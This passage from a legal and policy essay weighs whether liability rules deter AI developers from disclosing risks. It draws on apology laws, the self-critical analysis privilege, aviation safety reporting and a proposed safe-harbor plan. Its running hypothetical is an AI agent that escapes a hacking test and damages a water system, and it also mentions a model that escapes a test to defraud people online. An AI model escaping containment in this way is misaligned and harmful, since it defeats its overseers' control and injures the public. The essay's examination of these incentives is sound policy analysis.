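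None of this research settles the question about AI, because the studies of claims measured lawsuits rather than candor. Ho and Liu assumed that doctors apologised more often but did not observe whether they did. If McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi are right about why lawsuits increased, the laws may even have succeeded in getting doctors to tell patients more.

Keeping an AI developer's warning out of a trial may not remove the developer's reason to stay silent. Someone burned by her tap water may not know that an escaped AI agent was involved. Once the developer reports the escape, her lawyer can look for logs and witnesses, even if no jury ever sees the report. This applies less to a general warning given years before anyone is hurt, because it doesn't tell a particular victim whom to sue.

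### Privilege for self-critical reviews

Companies have also asked courts for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would let them refuse to hand over their internal safety reviews. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1970). After Frank Bredice died in 1966, the plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. The hospital held such meetings to keep its accreditation, on the understanding that they were confidential.

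The judge refused the request. He thought doctors would not criticise one another constructively if their suggestions could be used as accusations in a lawsuit, and that the meetings would end if plaintiffs could routinely obtain the minutes. He allowed an exception for extraordinary circumstances. His opinion is the classic statement of the argument for protecting candor, but he cited no evidence that meetings had stopped anywhere for this reason.

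The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument as applied to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, slipped on the deck and badly injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking mooring device and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial judge let the company withhold most of them, and the jury found no negligence. The appeals court ordered a new trial.

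The court reasoned that companies have strong reasons to review safety even if plaintiffs may read the results, because they want to prevent accidents and protect their reputations. Carmakers kept testing their cars after an internal memorandum on costs exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The court also doubted that such reviews were usually secret, because there is little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then hiding it from the crew. The minutes may show an injured person whether the company knew of the hazard, thought it dangerous and sent anyone to fix it.

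The Ninth Circuit treated investigations after an accident differently, because fear of disclosure is more likely to discourage an honest search for the cause when a lawsuit is expected. It also suggested that it might be unfair to force a company to hand over a damning assessment that the government had required. That reasoning would give an AI developer a better argument for withholding a risk assessment that California required than one it had volunteered, although the privilege is supposed to encourage voluntary assessments.

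*Dowling* arose under federal maritime law. In a federal suit based on state tort law, the state's privileges apply, and California leaves it to its legislature to create new ones. Even a court that recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis would not extend it to Senate testimony or a blog post, because the privilege covers only material a company has kept confidential.

A developer could try to protect internal reviews from disclosure by having its lawyers run them. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), a dispute over attorney-client privilege, the Ninth Circuit reversed an order to unseal documents from a county's critical incident review board. If developers used that arrangement for ordinary safety testing, engineers might speak freely to the lawyers while everyone else learned less.

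### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation protects the person who reports a mistake without protecting the airline from injury claims. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed how little information people in aviation shared. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA instead of the FAA, which could punish them.

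Under *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, the FAA may not use safety reports submitted to NASA in enforcement actions. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found another violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded, and NASA forwards reports about them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached.

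The regulation restricts only the FAA. It doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing or from asking the airline for its own records. Even this narrow protection seems to encourage reporting, since AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver.

A similar system for AI could collect reports of agents that escaped but hurt nobody. The sixty residents could still sue, because their injuries would count as an accident. However, anonymity would be harder to preserve. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a report described.

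### Four remedies for AI

Lawmakers could keep the present rules, exclude voluntary warnings from trials, require every developer to disclose the same facts, or shield developers that meet approved standards.

| Remedy | Who gains | Who loses | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Injured people | Outspoken developers, and anyone who needed a warning they withheld | Plaintiffs' lawyers quote remarks out of context; companies stop writing down concerns |
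| Exclusion of voluntary warnings | Outspoken developers, and the public if they say more | Injured people who lack other proof | A company labels damaging findings a "warning" to keep them from a jury |
| Disclosure by every developer | The public, injured people and candid developers | Secretive developers, and small ones that struggle with the cost | A company reports vaguely or avoids tests that might reveal a danger |
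| Safe harbor for meeting standards | Certified developers | People injured by conduct the safe harbor covers | Developers choose the most lenient certifier |

Leaving the rules alone makes sense if the reasoning in *Dowling* also holds for public warnings. It may not hold as well, because a company needs internal reviews to run safely but can usually operate without speaking frankly in public. But judges can already exclude a remark that would inflame a jury and prove little, so outspoken developers are less exposed than they may fear.

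Excluding voluntary warnings has the most troubling consequence, because an executive could tell the Senate that agents might attack water systems, and his company could later tell a jury that nobody had foreseen it. An Ohio malpractice case shows how plaintiffs might lose what may be the best evidence of a defendant's knowledge. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* recounts that a woman killed herself in a psychiatric hospital, and that her husband said the psychiatrist had told him she had talked about wanting to do so. The courts ruled for the psychiatrist and interpreted the state's apology law as covering admissions of error.

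Legislators could limit the loss of evidence by excluding only the warning, not the test results behind it, and by letting plaintiffs use the warning if the company denies having foreseen the danger. Rule 407, which restricts the use of later repairs as evidence, has a similar exception. But narrower protection would do less to reassure cautious company lawyers.

A disclosure duty deals with the disadvantage more directly. If every developer had to publish how many hacking tests it ran and how many agents escaped, a company could not make itself harder to sue by withholding those numbers. California and New York have already adopted duties of this general kind. No statute can sensibly require executives to reveal their private estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so they would still have some reason to withhold them. The public would lose less if those estimates stayed private, because an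 escape rate is much more useful than a guess about the whole field's future.

Mandatory disclosures can be uninformative, though. England's health service has a legal duty to apologise after certain incidents, but *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that the law defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, with no admission of fault. An AI company could likewise comply with a vague rule by writing that its agents "may behave unexpectedly". The rule would need to specify which tests companies must run as well as which numbers they must report, since a company that never tests for escapes can truthfully report none.

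Required disclosure is the most promising of the four options because it reduces the advantage developers gain by staying silent, without taking evidence away from injured people. The case for it rests on reasoning and analogy rather than on measured changes in AI developers' behavior.

### Ball's safe harbor and its critics

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the most detailed safe-harbor plan. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that earned a certificate could not be sued in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

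Ball bases his case for the plan on foreseeability. He argues that because intelligence is involved in everything people do, it is hard to name a harm that the maker of human-level AI could not have foreseen. He imagines apes who become intelligent by drinking from a spring, and asks whether the ape who sells the water should pay for everything the others do with their minds. He also compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers generally don't pay for customers' crimes. The comparison is weaker for a developer that has tested a particular model and found that it can help a novice make a weapon, since a phone company has no comparable knowledge of what its next customer could do.

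The plan would reduce the legal risk of some warnings. A certified developer could say that criminals might misuse its model without exposing itself to an ordinary negligence claim from their victims. But plaintiffs would still have reason to cite such warnings under the plan's exceptions. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff would have to show that the company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway, and would naturally start with the chief executive's statements. Developers that speak openly about risks might therefore remain easier to sue than those that stay silent.

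Ball acknowledges that developers may choose the most lenient certifier. He answers that if the government revoked a negligent certifier's license, every company that certifier covered would lose protection. That threat might make developers choose carefully, but it could also make officials reluctant to act, since they would be stripping protection from companies that had done nothing wrong. He also concedes that certifiers would need to hire people from the AI industry, who may hold shares in it, and suggests divestment rules and limits on how many such people certifiers employ.

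Victims would bear much of the cost. Ball criticises the tort system because only about half of the money it awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal vaccine compensation program. Yet his outline includes no compensation fund, so someone hurt by a customer's misuse might receive nothing from the developer. He suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, but notes that someone would then have to estimate the damage before any trial.

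Nuclear law is a less generous model. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. They think the promise of a liability cap could persuade AI developers to document their safety work thoroughly, but they also point out that capping what a company pays does not limit the harm an accident does.

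The residents in the water utility case could sue under Ball's plan as they can now, because he would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. His example is a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people online. So the plan would give the chief executive no new reason to speak openly about his company's hacking tests.
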